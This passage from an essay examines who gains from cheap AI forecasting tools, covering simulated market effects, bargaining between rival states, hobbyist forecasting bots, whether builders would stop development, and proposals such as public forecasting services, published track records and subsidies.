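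Market prices may limit this advantage by spreading what the best-equipped traders have worked out. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares two investors. One visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, and the other uses AI to find a pattern in public reports. When the second investor trades on the pattern, the price moves, and people who could not have done the analysis can learn something from the price change.

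In Shimao's simulated markets, the benefit of upgrading to a more powerful model fell by 44% as more traders adopted one. The market price became 12.4% more useful to observers with simple forecasting tools and 6.8% less useful to those with advanced ones. But traders with good AI relied less on private discoveries, such as a supplier's orders, so prices contained less new information.

The simulations don't establish how large these effects are in real markets. Data on US companies fit part of the theory. Adding current market information reduced a simple model's error in forecasting earnings by 0.60% and a more advanced model's by only 0.14%. Even if the theory is right, it covers only advantages that people use by trading. When a government plans against a rival, no public price reveals the government's conclusions to that rival.

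### Rivals who see the same forecast

A forecast that both sides trust could prevent some wars. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. If both think the first country has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 60 − 20 = 40 from a war and the second expects 40 − 20 = 20. Both would prefer any division that gives the first country between 40 and 80 to a war. But if each country thinks its own chance of winning is 75%, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. If they both believed the same forecast, they could find a division that both prefer to war.

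A private forecast can instead lead to war. Suppose both countries put their chances at 50%, so the second would give up as much as 70 to avoid a war. The first gets a private forecast that it is 95% likely to win, which makes a war worth 75 to it. It demands more than the second will give, and they fight. The second country would have conceded more if it had believed the forecast, but a country that was bluffing would also claim to have one. Hirshleifer notes that sellers of foreknowledge face the same problem, since anybody can claim to have it.

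A forecaster that neither side controlled, with a long public record, would be easier to believe, but it still wouldn't have access to either army's secrets. Sharing the 95% forecast would also help the stronger country take at least 75% of the territory without a fight. That would save lives, but almost all the gain in territory would go to the stronger country.

Even an accurate forecast shared by two rival countries could lead to war. If both can see that one of them will be much stronger in two years, the other has a reason to attack now. The forecasting tournaments didn't test whether shared forecasts make rival governments less likely to miscalculate.

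### How far cheap forecasts spread the benefit

Price is the best evidence that ordinary people could benefit. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question like the one about colds. FutureSearch charged $8, and in July 2026 it gave new users $20 in free credits.

A low price may not last, because startups sometimes charge little while they look for customers. Preseen, the other system Alexander tried, had a waiting list. People also differ in what they can do with a forecast. Someone who learns that their home has a 30% chance of flooding may not be able to afford to move, while an insurer with the same forecast can raise its prices immediately.

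Hobbyists' success in Metaculus's tournaments shows that skill in building forecasting bots is widespread. But entrants get free use of some leading models and forecast only a few hundred questions, so the results don't show that hobbyists could compete without the AI companies' help, or against a firm that forecasts 100,000 questions.

Open models give people more independence, because anyone can run a small one such as OpenForecaster, and the company that trained its starting model can't withdraw it. A slightly worse forecast may be nearly as useful as the best one to a local charity choosing between two projects, but it may be worth nothing in trading, where someone with a better forecast can profit at the user's expense.

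### Whether builders would stop

Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, argues that the harm from altruistic work on them is naturally limited, because builders can use each version to judge whether further work would do more good than harm, and stop if it wouldn't.

Using a forecasting tool to decide whether to stop developing it would require a causal forecast of how continued development would affect society over many years. Such forecasts are among the hardest to make and to check. Stopping would be easiest early on, when the tool would be least reliable. By the time the tool was reliable enough to detect the harm, other people might already have copied it.

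An accurate forecast also doesn't make builders care about harm to others. Suppose a company expects to make $5 million from a new version of its tool and correctly forecasts that customers will use it to take $20 million from people without such tools. The company bears none of that loss, so it has a financial reason to continue. A charity building the same tool would stop if it counted everyone's losses. But if only the charity stops, the field loses its most careful builder and most of the harm still happens.

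Gooen's argument is therefore most convincing for builders who care about the people affected and whose competitors would not take their place. These builders could strengthen the argument by stating in advance which forecast would make them stop, and by asking an independent forecaster for that forecast. Otherwise, they might distrust the tool on the one question where its answer threatened their project.

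Gooen accepts that repressive governments could use better forecasts to control people, and that companies could take advantage of customers whose behaviour they can predict better than the customers can. But Gooen expects the benefits to be larger, and sees no clear reason why forecasting tools would greatly change existing balances of power. The claim about power is more plausible if rivals get the tools at about the same time. A company using an unreleased model, or a government with far more computing power than its neighbours, might have them first.

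### Spreading the benefit

A public forecasting service would do the research once and let everyone use it. AI systems could split up a difficult question, check one another's findings and keep the results for related questions. Traders have a reason to hide how they reached a forecast, but a public service could publish its evidence and let readers challenge it. Bright Line Watch's page of AI forecasts about American democracy is a small example of such a service. Charities or governments would probably have to pay for it, because it is hard to sell something that everyone can read for free.

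Such a service suits pandemic warnings, which are more useful when more people act on them. It is less suitable for questions such as which power station an attacker could most easily disable, so somebody would have to decide which forecasts to withhold. Whoever paid for the service might also influence its answers. Alexander worries more generally that companies or governments could bias AI forecasters, and suggests using prediction markets as a check. Cheap AI forecasters could bet on thousands of questions that now attract too little money. A market price would help people choose between two systems that disagreed, but it wouldn't show why they disagreed, and insiders could still profit from the market.

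Publishing forecasters' track records costs less than building a new service. It helps people choose a good forecaster and makes exaggerated claims easier to expose. Forethought also wants outsiders to be able to inspect how important tools work, so they can settle disputes about which ones to trust. But a hedge fund with an excellent private system has little reason to publish its record, so track records are least useful for checking the forecasters most likely to use their skill against others.

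Subsidising good systems for governments and civil society groups would reduce that inequality more directly. For occasional questions, price is already a minor obstacle, since 1,000 forecasts at $8 each cost $8,000. An organisation may have more trouble finding staff who can ask precise questions, or a system it trusts with confidential information. Subsidies matter more for constant monitoring. A health agency forecasting 2,000 outbreak questions a week at that price would spend about $830,000 a year, which a poor country might not be able to afford. Donors would also have to choose which agencies to support, because a government could use the same system to predict protests as well as outbreaks.

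Even with all of these measures, outsiders would not know how well AI companies' unreleased models forecast. The companies could disclose this by entering the models in public tests, and they could also say whether they use the models' forecasts for trading or lobbying. Disclosure would reveal a company's lead without reducing it, and outsiders would find it hard to verify what the company said about trading or lobbying.

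A company could share more of the benefit by using its best unreleased model to forecast outbreaks and other public dangers, then publishing the forecasts and the evidence for them. The public would get the forecasts without access to a model that might be dangerous in other ways. The company would have to publish the forecasts before acting on them, since otherwise it could trade on them first and announce the danger afterwards, as Hirshleifer's speculator does.
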